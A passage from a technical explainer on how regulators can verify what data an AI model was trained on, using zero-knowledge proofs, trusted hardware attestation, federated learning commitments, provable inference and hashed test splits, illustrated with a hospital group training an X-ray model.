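| Liang and colleagues (2026) | The model has a certain loss on inputs the auditor chose | Language models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the operations covered, checked in under 0.5 seconds |

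Liang and colleagues leave the training data out of the proof. The auditor first decides what to measure, but reveals the test inputs only after the trainer has committed to the finished weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's loss on those inputs, which shows how well the hidden model performs, whatever data produced it. A regulator who suspects that a developer trained on a particular stolen report could still use this method by submitting the report as a test input. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorized it.

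The stability score is more closely tied to the data. To calculate it, the trainer repeatedly makes small changes to the weights and measures how much the loss on the training records changes. Overfitted or backdoored models tend to be less stable. A good score is evidence of quality, but a model could also score well if it wasn't trained by the declared procedure.

Namazi and colleagues try to prove which dataset a model was trained on. An authority signs information about the dataset, and the proof links that information to commitments to the model's weights and to one of its answers. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the claimed data. However, the proof skips the training steps, so it doesn't check the arithmetic that turned the data into weights. A regulator who suspects the hospital group of lying about that arithmetic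 would want the slower kind of proof.

Melissaris and colleagues can verify XGBoost training without repeating it. Given the finished trees, their protocol works out where each record ends up and confirms that each split was the best one available. It checks the trees in parallel, although XGBoost builds them one after another. On three datasets, including one on breast cancer, their whole-number version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy. A hospital that predicts illness from a table of blood tests could use this approach. For X-rays, it would need a neural network, and nobody knows how to recognise correct training from a network's final weights alone.

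### From fine-tuning to the largest models

Of the systems that prove every step, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* comes closest to the hospital's case, because the group also started from an existing model. The trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so 312,500 steps would take 61 to 113 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists the size of the language model in that paper as unreported, so it is hard to judge how the time would grow with a larger one. Another LoRA system in the survey, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

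Xia and colleagues give several reasons why the proofs need so many computing resources. GPUs are built for quick arithmetic with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic with numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values would take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

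These systems also do not prove ordinary training exactly. The ones that Xia and colleagues measured must first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. That increase may be acceptable to a hospital, but a company training the largest models would probably want a proof that covers its usual number formats.

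Such a company would also be unlikely to accept a proof that doubled its bill, so the extra cost would have to stay at a few percent. One way to get there is to commit to every step and prove only a random few. If a proof costs 1,000 times as much as the step, a budget of 5% covers one step in 20,000, or about 16 of the hospital's 312,500. The 50,000 undeclared X-rays from the earlier example, which alter about 1,560 steps, would escape about 92% of the time. The odds change quickly as proofs get cheaper:

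| Cost of a proof, compared with the step | Steps proved on a 5% budget | Chance that 1,560 altered steps all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1 in 20,000 | 92% |
| 100 times | 1 in 2,000 | 46% |
| 10 times | 1 in 200 | 0.04% |

Proving randomly chosen steps is therefore plausible at frontier scale if proving each step takes about 100 times less computation than it does with VeriLoRA. As with replays, the regulator would still have to draw the steps after the developer had committed to the whole run.

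### False data behind a valid proof

All these proofs concern the committed data, whether or not the data are genuine. If the hospital group invents records for a million patients, commits to them and trains on them correctly, it can produce a valid proof. Tan, Gascón and colleagues exclude this kind of cheating from their threat model. They assume that somebody has authenticated the dataset, and note that earlier work on proofs of training relies on the same assumption.

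The proof can include the authentication. Suppose each X-ray machine signs its pictures, or an independent registry signs each record. The group can then prove that every committed record has a valid signature from an approved key, without revealing the record or which machine signed it. The regulator would have to trust the machines or the registry, but it would no longer have to take the group's word for where the records came from.

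Where the law allows it, an inspector can also read a small random sample of the records. If 1% of the records are fake, a sample of 300 will include at least one fake about 95% of the time. But the inspector may not recognise a good fake from the record alone, and would have to trace some of the patients through appointment books or their doctors.

### Trusted hardware

The group could avoid most of the computation a cryptographic proof requires by training the model on a chip with a trusted execution environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes these environments as isolated parts of a processor that can keep a program and its data secret while certifying which program ran. The regulator could approve a training program, and the group could run it on its own patients' records. The regulator would then receive a signed statement with the digests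 of the program, the data and the finished model.

This starts with measurement, which here means hashing software before it runs. When the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next one and reports the digest to the chip. The chip keeps a running value in a register, and software can extend this value but not overwrite it:

new value = H(old value ∘ digest of the next component)

The firmware, the operating system and the training program each change the register's value. The training program later adds the digests of the dataset and the finished weights. If somebody loads an altered operating system, the register will hold a different value, and no later software can restore the expected value without breaking the hash function.

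The regulator then sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the register value, using a key that the chip's owner cannot extract. The result is called a quote, and the random number keeps the group from reusing an old quote. To verify the quote, the regulator checks the signature, confirms with the manufacturer's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and recalculates the register value from a list of components it has approved.

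*AICert*, a prototype from 2024, shows how this works for training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes it as a collaboration between the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, and the security company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found on most server motherboards. The TPM measures the software, and AICert produces a certificate that ties the weights to the training code and data. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

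Aguirre and Millet list several limits of their prototype. It covers only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data publicly available online. When they published it, no outside party had audited it, nobody had tested its robustness, and it could not detect poisoned data. They also mention a virtual TPM, software that does a TPM's job for a rented machine. A verifier who accepts its signature is trusting the cloud provider as well.

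Mithril Security's *AICert* page advertises that customers can prove the absence of copyrighted or biased data. But the certificate, like any digest, only identifies the files. Anyone can check such claims about public data by reading it. For patient records, the regulator could instead supply a second program that inspects them inside the protected environment and reports only the result. The chip would measure this program along with the rest.

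The list of data may be incomplete if the training program can download files during the run, as with provenance from a hosted platform. Allen and colleagues also point out that when a trusted computer fetches data from a website, the hardware can show which site the data came from but not whether the data is accurate.

### Who could forge a quote

A verifier can trust a quote only if it can trust the chip's signing key. The manufacturer, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist. A firmware bug could let an attacker alter the program after the chip has measured it. Namazi and colleagues also mention side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or memory use.

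Physical access is a particular problem because the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine. Chip makers design much of this protection for customers who rent computers and distrust the other software on them. In 2025, academic researchers attached inexpensive devices to servers' memory and extracted the keys used to sign quotes. A hospital group that did the same could sign a quote for a training run that never happened.

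The regulator can reduce this risk by accepting quotes only from machines in a data centre that the group doesn't control. The regulator then has to trust the company that runs the data centre, and that company must not be able to read the patients' records. Rival governments may find even this unacceptable, because only a few companies make suitable chips and most of them are in one country or its allies.

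*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* recommends combining the two methods. Trusted hardware would control access to the data and enforce the training settings, while zero-knowledge proofs would cover the numerical work. For the hospital, a combination that needs less computation might be a quote for the whole run and proofs for a few random steps. Even with a forged quote, the group would still need numbers that fit the equations for those steps.

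### Bringing the inspection to the data

The regulator could also run its replay tests at the hospital. The two sides would set up a cluster of computers with no connection to the outside. The hospital group would load the records, code and checkpoints, and the regulator would load its testing software. Only a short result would leave the room, and both sides would then watch the disks being wiped or destroyed.

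The length of the result limits how much private information can leak. A "pass" or "fail" can leak at most one bit. A table of a thousand 32-bit measurements can leak up to four kilobytes, and malicious testing software could hide dozens of patients' names and diagnoses in the last digits of the measurements. The group should read the software before it runs and require a fixed format with rounded numbers.

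Either side could also tamper with the computers. The group might supply ones that always report a pass, and the regulator might bring one with a hidden recorder. To guard against this, they could buy the computers together and let each side choose some at random to take apart. This arrangement is clumsier than emailing a proof, and other countries' regulators would have to take the inspectors' word for the result. But it works with ordinary training code at ordinary speed, so it's the most realistic option for a model too large for today's proofs.

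### Proving a single property of the data

Sometimes the regulator needs only one fact about the dataset, such as whether about half of the patients are women. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) calls demonstrating such a fact "property attestation". One of the paper's test datasets consists of hand X-rays, with the share of female patients varying from 20% to 80%.

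Their method that needs the least computation looks for traces of the property in the model. The verifier collects similar data and draws many datasets from it, some with the required share of women and some without. It trains a "shadow model" on each dataset. It then trains a classifier to tell from a model's first-layer weights which kind of dataset the model was trained on, and applies this classifier to the trainer's model. The trainer has to reveal the model's weights but none of the training records. The classifier sometimes accepts a model whose training data lacked the required share, and sometimes rejects one whose data had it.

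The more reliable method splits the data between two servers, run by companies that must not share what they receive. Suppose three patients have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a woman. The trainer splits each value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo 10:

| Patient | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
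| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total, modulo 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Each server adds up its own column and learns nothing about any patient. The totals, 3 and 9, sum to 12, which is 2 modulo 10, so there are two women. The servers then train the model from the same shares. Otherwise, the trainer could show the servers a balanced dataset and train on a different one.

Training on shares takes a lot of computation, so Duddu and colleagues combine the methods. The verifier can set the classifier to accept no more than 5% of unsuitable datasets and let trainers who fail ask for the full cryptographic check. Alternatively, it can set the classifier to reject no more than 5% of suitable datasets and run the cryptographic check on a random selection of those that pass. The hospital's regulator would probably prefer the first, stricter setting, because an honest group that fails can appeal.

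A group that has already committed to its records could prove in zero knowledge what share of its patients are women, and use the same commitment in its proof of training. The regulator should still choose the property carefully. If 500,000 of a million patients are women but every pneumonia patient is a man, the overall share looks ideal even though the model was trained on no women with pneumonia. Asking for the share within each diagnosis would reveal this. Exact counts also carry a privacy risk. If the number of women falls from 500,000 to 499,999 after one patient withdraws, anyone who knows of the withdrawal learns that the patient was a woman.

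Other proofs concern how strongly a single record can affect a model. In differentially private training, the software limits each record's gradient and adds random noise, so the finished model depends very little on any one patient. VeriDP, another system in the survey by Xia and colleagues, proves that the trainer did both. Generating the proof takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core for models with up to 11.2 million weights. Even at the fastest rate, ten passes over a million X-rays would take 39 days.

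### Checking the model behind an answer

A proof of training covers the weights at the end of the run. Clinics that send X-rays to the hospital group's server see only the answers, so they can't tell whether the group is using those weights or a different model, perhaps one that is cheaper to run or has had extra training on forbidden records.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem for language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

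The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures for one NVIDIA H100 GPU:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
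| Proving | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times on average, 94 times under the heaviest load |

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, an earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would need about nine seconds. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary use and infeasible for large models.

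Even at 72 times the normal GPU time, proving every reply would take too much computation, but customers can ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies. If the provider has to prove one reply in 1,000, its GPU time rises by 7% to 9%. A provider that secretly used another model for 5,000 replies would then have a more than 99% chance of being asked for a proof it couldn't produce. The customer has to choose which replies to check after receiving them, or the provider could use the right model only when it expected a check.

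Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build the system. The developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main security properties. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there could leak information about the weights, but it wouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false answer.

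FlashProve identifies a model by its own form of commitment to the weights, while the hospital group's signed training statement contains the SHA-256 digest of a file. To link the two, the regulator needs evidence that both values refer to the same weights. If the regulator is allowed to hold the weights, it can check them against both values itself. Otherwise, the group could have trusted hardware do this check, or prove its training with a commitment that the later proofs can reuse. Providers often round a model's weights to a shorter number format before serving it, which changes the commitment, so the group would also have to prove the rounding.

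## Data and training divided among several parties

In the example so far, one hospital group has held all the records and run all the training. When several organisations share the work, each can vouch for only part of it. Five independent hospitals may hold records of different patients, or a hospital and a pharmacy chain may hold different information about the same patients. A developer who fine-tunes a model usually starts from weights that someone else trained.

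### One root for five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals have 200,000 X-rays each and may not send them to one another. They can still train a model together using federated learning, which leaves the X-rays where they are. In each round, a coordinator sends out the current model, every hospital trains it on its own X-rays and returns an update (the change in the weights), and the coordinator averages the updates. Updates from hospitals with more X-rays usually count for more in the average.

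Before training starts, each hospital builds a Merkle tree of salted record hashes and signs the root. The coordinator then hashes the five roots in a fixed order:

R = H(root_A ∘ root_B ∘ root_C ∘ root_D ∘ root_E)

Changing any of the million records would change R. To show that an X-ray belongs to the joint dataset, hospital A sends the record, its salt, 18 hashes from its own tree, and the other four hospitals' roots. The verifier then recomputes R. If two hospitals publish the same root, one has probably copied it from the other, and asking both for a few records would show which.

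R does not show that hospital A trained on the records it committed to. It also does not show whether A and B have a patient in common, because they salted their records separately. R describes the data at one moment, so a hospital could swap some records after the third round and put the originals back before an inspection.

### Catching changes between rounds

Exposing such a swap requires evidence from each hospital in every round. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) gets this evidence from the processors in the participants' servers. Each training task runs in an isolated part of the machine, called an exclave. When the task ends, a separate security processor signs a record with hashes of the code, the model received, the training data and the resulting update. The data hash is a salted Merkle root, and software checks the data against the tree as the task reads it.

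An auditor links the records wherever one task's output hash matches another's input hash, which gives a graph of the whole run. If hospital C changes its data after round three, a new hash appears in round four. The auditor can also see from the graph if a hospital skipped an agreed step, such as removing names, or if a coordinator left out a participant's update.

Unlike much ordinary trusted hardware, an exclave keeps no keys in memory. Its only secret is the signing key in the security processor, so reading the memory doesn't help anyone forge a record. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody physically extracts that key. Their system reduced training speed by less than 12%. Exclaves need changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, so the prototype uses a substitute with slightly weaker security.

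Hospitals may have good reasons to change their data, since new patients keep arriving. A hospital that keeps its records in the order it receives them can publish a new root with a consistency proof, as public logs do, to show that it only added records.

### Linking an update to committed records

Without special hardware, a hospital could prove every step of its local training in zero knowledge, but this would take the large amount of computation described in the previous section. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) uses a proof that requires less computation for a consortium of hospitals. The hospital commits to its records and its update, then proves that the updated model's loss on the committed records is below an agreed limit and that the number of records is what the hospital claims. The count matters because a hospital that claimed 1,200,000 records instead of 200,000 would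 raise its share of the average from 20% to 60%.

One experiment tested the loss limit, without the proofs, on handwritten digits with 100 participants. In two of the 100 rounds, a fifth of the participants sent a model that always predicted "0". Final accuracy was 49.4% when the coordinator rejected updates that exceeded the limit and 33.1% when it accepted every update.

The limit helps against crude sabotage but is weak evidence of where an update came from. The proof does not cover local training, so a hospital could train on forbidden X-rays as well as its own and still pass, as long as the model did well on the declared ones. George and colleagues suggest that members register their commitments when they join, so that later proofs refer to the same data.

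One proof for a calculation on only four 28-by-28-pixel images took about 80 seconds to generate and under a second to check. A hospital with 200,000 X-rays would probably have to prove the loss on a small sample. Someone else should choose that sample after the hospital has committed to its records and its update.

### Checking the inputs to a joint computation

The hospitals could instead split their records into random-looking shares, as in the earlier count of women, and send the shares to several servers that train the model together. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. The protocol ensures that the model is trained on the shares, provided enough of the servers are honest. The regulator still needs to know that the shares were made from the committed records.

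The servers could recompute a standard hash from the shares, but hash functions rely on operations that are slow to carry out this way. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, present a faster check in a system called Arc. Each hospital uses its data as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the data are 3, 1 and 4, the polynomial is

g(z) = 3z + z² + 4z³

The hospital publishes a commitment to this polynomial. After it has sent its shares, the servers draw a random value for z, here 2, and each calculates the polynomial from its own shares. In this example, the shares add up to the data modulo 101:

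| | Data | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of z | 3 | 70 | 34 |
| Coefficient of z² | 1 | 20 | 82 |
| Coefficient of z³ | 4 | 9 | 96 |
| Value at z = 2, modulo 101 | 42 | 90 | 53 |

The servers' results, 90 and 53, add up to 143, which is 42 modulo 101. The hospital then proves that the polynomial it committed to also equals 42 at z = 2. If it had given the servers 3, 2 and 4, they would have got 46 instead. As with sumcheck, a cheating hospital has almost no chance of passing, because two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than three points. Arc also adds a secret random number to the result so that the value reveals nothing about the data.

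The table shows what the checks add to training with three servers on a local network, assuming that the servers follow the protocol. The researchers extrapolated some of the larger figures.

| Task | Weights | Training on shares | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
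| Small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

With Arc, the check is no longer the obstacle, but training on shares is still very slow. Training the language model for one pass over 2,500 samples took 5.4 days. Hospitals that plan to use Arc should publish a polynomial commitment alongside their SHA-256 roots from the start.

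Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc for audits long after training. A clinic that doubts a prediction can ask, for example, which hospital's data influenced it most. The hospitals enter their data again, and the protocol identifies any hospital whose data no longer match its commitment. An honest hospital that had deleted a patient's records after the patient withdrew consent would also fail this check, so the consortium needs a rule for withdrawals before it starts.

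### Hidden updates and the auditor

Federated learning keeps X-rays inside each hospital, but an update can still reveal something about them. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the coordinator. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change a weight by 2, 5 and −1. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 8, and B and C on 17:

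```
A sends    2 + 40 +  8  =   50
B sends    5 - 40 + 17  =  -18
C sends   -1 -  8 - 17  =  -26
                  total      6
```

The random numbers cancel out, so the coordinator gets the correct total without learning any hospital's update. But if C sends 974 instead of −26, the total becomes 1,006, and the coordinator can't tell which hospital caused it. Secure aggregation protects confidentiality but cannot stop participants from sending malformed updates (*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, 2026).

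An auditor who wants to replay hospital C's training needs to see its individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Filters against poisoned updates have the same problem, because they compare updates with one another. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* why comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation. A program normally stops comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but stopping there would leak information about hidden numbers, so it has to do the maximum amount of work every time.

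Their own system lets the coordinator see every update. The coordinator discards updates that point in an unusual direction, then proves to everyone else that it applied the rule correctly, without revealing the updates or how many it discarded. Under attack, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes. George and colleagues also have to choose between secrecy and thorough checking. Their basic version makes each update public, while their encrypted version hides it but proves only that it isn't too large, and a harmful update can stay within that limit.

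The hospitals could resolve much of this conflict by giving the coordinator and the auditor different access. In *zkFL-Health* (2025), each participant signs a salted hash of its update, which commits it to that update but doesn't show what data produced it. If the hospitals signed such a hash in every round and kept the updates, an auditor could later pick a round at random, visit one hospital, and replay its training on the committed records. The auditor would also have to check that the update plus its random numbers equals what the hospital sent. The coordinator would still see only totals.

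Proof that a party took part in training might be enough to settle some disputes, such as who has a right to use the model. *FedPoP* (2025) lets a participant prove this anonymously for a run with secure aggregation.

### Finding shared patients

When two hospitals that train a model together have the same X-ray, the model trains on it twice as often and is more likely to memorize it. The patient might also withdraw consent at one hospital without knowing that the other has a copy. Private set intersection lets organisations find the records they have in common without revealing the rest.

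*Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two servers for a related task. One holds a secret key k and helps the hospitals turn each record m into a tag, H(m)ᵏ. The other compares the tags. Identical records get identical tags, but an outsider without k can't check a guessed record against the tags.

The key server must not learn the record, so the hospital disguises it first. In a toy version with numbers modulo 23, let H(m) be 4 and k be 5:

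1. The hospital picks a random exponent, 3, and sends 4³, which is 18.
2. The key server returns 18⁵, which is 3.
3. The hospital removes its exponent by raising the answer to the power 4, and gets 12. (Raising to the power 3 and then to the power 4 returns the original number here.)

The tag is 12, the same as 4⁵. Another hospital with the same record would get 12 whatever exponent it picked.

The comparison server allows only one hospital at a time to train on each shared record, and another takes over if that hospital drops out. The server learns which hospitals share a record, but not what it contains. If the two servers worked together, they could compute tags for guessed records, so Wang and colleagues assume they don't. They also assume honest participants, because a dishonest hospital could submit a tag for a record it had guessed. If it were then told not to train on that record,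 it would learn that another hospital had it.

The implementation finds only exact matches. The tags also aren't linked to the Merkle roots, so a hospital could leave a patient out of the comparison and still train on that patient's X-ray. An auditor could check for this by choosing random records from the committed trees and asking for their tags.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) reports deduplication times for 50 participants with about 524,000 records each, 30% of them duplicates. One version of the protocol took 1,160 seconds and the other took 7,653, but the slower version required less computing from the participants (111 seconds compared with 641). Even two hours is short compared with most training runs, so running time is not a good reason for five hospitals to skip this check.

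### Different columns about the same people

Now suppose that a hospital has X-rays and a pharmacy chain has prescriptions, and they want to train one model on both. Each can commit to its own table, but the two roots don't show which rows belong together:

| Row | Hospital | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ali, X-ray | Berg, antibiotic |
| 2 | Berg, X-ray | Chen, inhaler |
| 3 | Chen, X-ray | Diaz, none |

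Joining these tables by row number would combine Ali's X-ray with Berg's antibiotic, even though both roots are valid. The two organisations therefore need a common record identifier, such as a national health number. They can match the numbers by private set intersection, keep only the shared patients, sort them in an agreed order, and each build a new tree. Each record's hash should cover the identifier. An auditor can then pick row 512, get the record and an inclusion proof from each organisation, and check that the identifiers are equal.

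Matching records reveals private information even if neither side shares any X-rays or prescriptions. The hospital learns which of its patients use the pharmacy, and the pharmacy learns which of its customers have had X-rays. If one of the organisations were an HIV clinic, a match alone would reveal a diagnosis. The health numbers could be guessed from their plain hashes as easily as the eight-digit patient numbers could. More elaborate protocols can hide the list of matches and pass the joined rows directly into a multi-party computation, but both sides usually still learn how many people they share. The auditor's spot check also combines both organisations' information about a person, so the auditor needs permission to see both.

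### What the base model was trained on

The five hospitals could account for every X-ray in every round and still not know everything that shaped their model. If they started from a general image model, their records would lead to this:

```
xray-model            4bd2...
  patient records     combined root R
  base model          30c9...
    training data     unknown
```

A patient might find that all five hospitals had honoured her withdrawal, although the base model had already been trained on her X-ray from a public collection.

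The regulator can use the digest 30c9… to identify the base model. As with synthetic data, the regulator can then follow signed statements from one developer to the next for as long as they exist. Many developers release weights without the data, in which case the statements stop at a weights file that anyone can identify by its hash, but nobody outside the company can tell what data was used to train it.

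Some developers offer fine-tuning only through their own servers, so the hospitals can't hash the base weights. They have to rely on a model name, which the developer could reuse for different weights. Guo and colleagues cite OpenAI's model card for GPT-5, which describes filtering to reduce personal information in the training data, and point out that outsiders can't verify claims about training if they can only query the model. Hospitals that expect to be held responsible for all the training data should choose a base model with published data and a reproducible training run, even if it performs somewhat worse.

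### Marked copies of the same data

Suppose the five hospitals each buy the same reference collection of X-rays through *Attestream*, which hides different marks in each customer's copy so the supplier can trace a leak. The hospitals then report five different digests for essentially one dataset, and an exact comparison of the images finds no duplicates.

The marks are small but hard to remove. For tables with locations, the system shifts each position by roughly 55 metres. For documents, it chooses between equivalent words or phrasings. In tests with 50 customers, 40 leaked table rows identified the source every time with moderate noise added. The image marks survived heavy JPEG compression.

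*Attestream* deals with the unequal digests through linked records:

1. The supplier registers the digest of the original data.
2. For each delivery, it registers the digest of the customer's copy with a link to the original's record. The customer countersigns.
3. A customer that trains a model registers the model's digest with links to the delivery and to any earlier version of the model.
4. A customer that passes the model on registers the transfer, and the recipient countersigns.

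The links from five models lead to five deliveries, which all link to one original. The countersignature prevents the customer from denying that it received a copy, and the supplier from later planting a different copy and blaming the customer for a leak. But the customer never sees the original, so its signature can't confirm that the supplier linked the right one. An auditor can check the link by getting the original and the customer's marking key from the supplier, recreating the copy and comparing digests.

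### What a blockchain adds

*Attestream* normally keeps these records on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain by agreeing on each new entry. A public log with outside witnesses is already hard to rewrite, but its operator can refuse an entry or go offline. Allen and colleagues list availability and resistance to censorship among the strengths of blockchains, and note that a blockchain alone doesn't keep data confidential.

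A blockchain can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that act on the entries. In *Attestream*, a contract stops deliveries to a customer who hasn't registered a model within an agreed time. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a contract compares the hashes that participants post and flags anyone who resubmits an old model to avoid training. Participants also put up a stake that others can challenge if an update fails its proof.

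The cost depends mostly on the type of blockchain. A full round of the four *Attestream* records costs about $13 on Ethereum's main network at the prices its evaluation assumes, and about $0.13 on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. If the five hospitals each registered one dataset digest in each of 100 rounds, they would pay roughly $1,050 on the main network or $10.50 on a rollup. They could instead combine all 500 digests into one Merkle root and pay for a single entry, but an entry made at the end would no longer prove when each round took place.

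*Attestream* can also work with an audited database that periodically publishes a hash of its contents on a public blockchain. For five hospitals that know one another and answer to the same regulator, this or a witnessed log is probably enough. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties can't agree on anyone to run the log, or when they want automatic payments and penalties. On a public blockchain, outsiders will probably see who trains and how often.

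## Hashing test sets and showing that they were not trained on

The hospital group reports that its model found 91% of the pneumonia cases in a test set. This figure means little if the group picked the X-rays after seeing the results, or if the model had already trained on them. Hashes help with both problems, though the second is much harder to solve.

### Which questions a score refers to

Two developers can report scores on the same benchmark (a public test set) even though one used a corrected edition or left out some questions. If both publish a digest of the questions and answers they used, a reader can check whether the digests match.

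The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for testing language models, can keep more detailed records. For each question, it saves separate hashes of the question's full row in the dataset, the prompt sent to the model, and the correct answer. Suppose two developers report scores of 71% and 78%. If the row hashes match but the prompt hashes don't, they asked the same questions with different prompts. The row hash depends on the order of the columns, so it can change even when the question hasn't.

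These three hashes don't cover the scoring. According to *Concepts & Architecture* in the harness's documentation, a task combines a dataset with a prompt template and scoring rules, and filters can process the model's reply before scoring. Suppose the correct answer is "B" and the model replies "The answer is B." An exact comparison gives the model a point only if a filter first extracts the letter. An evaluation report should therefore include digests of the template and the scoring code. The hospital's result also depends on scoring, because its model gives each X-ray a probability of pneumonia. If the group lowered the threshold for a positive result from 50% to 30%, the model would probably find more than 91% of the cases, with more false alarms, but the test set's digest would stay the same.

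According to *Entry Points*, another page of the documentation, the harness attaches a Git commit hash, the random seeds and software details to the results. The commit hash doesn't cover uncommitted edits. Users can also pick individual questions to test. The saved settings don't record that choice, so a reader needs the hashes of the individual questions to notice it.

Lighteval, a similar tool, combines the hashes of individual questions into one hash per task. The example in Hugging Face's *Saving and reading results* has separate hashes for the questions, the full prompts, and the model's input and output tokens. That example comes from a run on just one of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so its hashes cover that question and not the whole benchmark. Each hash is also only 64 bits long, which is too short to rule out a deliberate collision.

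Lighteval also gives tasks a version number for the metric and dataset, as Hugging Face's *Logging* explains, but maintainers must remember to change it. Lighteval's update *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching* added a hash of each task's settings, which changes automatically when someone edits them.

### Splitting patients by hash

A hash can also decide which patients go into the test set. For example, the hospital group could hash each patient's number with SHA-256, read the first two characters as a number from 0 to 255, and use the patient for testing if the result is below 51. That puts about 20% of patients in the test set:

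| Patient | Start of digest | As a number | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6b | 107 | Training |
| 2 | d4 | 212 | Training |
| 3 | 4e | 78 | Training |
| 4 | 4b | 75 | Training |
| 5 | ef | 239 | Training |
| 6 | e7 | 231 | Training |
| 7 | 79 | 121 | Training |
| 8 | 2c | 44 | Test |
| 9 | 19 | 25 | Test |
| 10 | 4a | 74 | Training |

When patient 11 is added, the software hashes the new patient's number to assign the patient to a set, and the other patients stay in the sets they were already in. Shuffling the enlarged list instead would usually give a different split, even with the same random seed, so a patient from the old test set could end up in the new training data.

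The group has to hash the patient's ID rather than the record. Suppose a patient has five X-rays and the software assigns each one separately. If one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The model could learn to recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis, so its test score would overstate how well it does on new patients. Correcting a label would also change the record's hash, which would move the record to the other set about a third of the time.

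Each patient has to have the same identifier at every hospital, because a patient with different numbers at two hospitals could end up in both sets. The group could also cheat by adding a word in front of every patient number, trying 1,000 different words and keeping the split with the best score. To prevent this, the regulator can choose the word after the group has committed to its records and before training starts.

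### Committing to a secret test

Suppose the regulator collects 10,000 X-rays of its own for a secret test. Before it scores any model, it salts and hashes each X-ray with its label, builds a Merkle tree, and publishes the root with the number of X-rays and a digest of the scoring code. Afterwards, it can release the X-rays, labels and salts, or show them to an outside auditor if they are too private to publish. Anyone who has them can check that the regulator didn't change an X-ray or label to favour one developer.

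The commitment doesn't show that the regulator kept the test secret. An employee could have sold it, and a developer who runs the model on its own server receives all the X-rays during the first test and could save them for training. The regulator should either run the model itself or collect new X-rays for each round.

Dates can be strong evidence that a model did not train on a test. If the group timestamps its model's digest on 9 March and the regulator's X-rays were taken in April, the model cannot have trained on them. Appointment records can support that date. A new test made of written questions, however, may contain old material. Anand (2026) notes in *How Much Is Left Matters* that versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest, were online before the contest.

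### Proving that a question is absent

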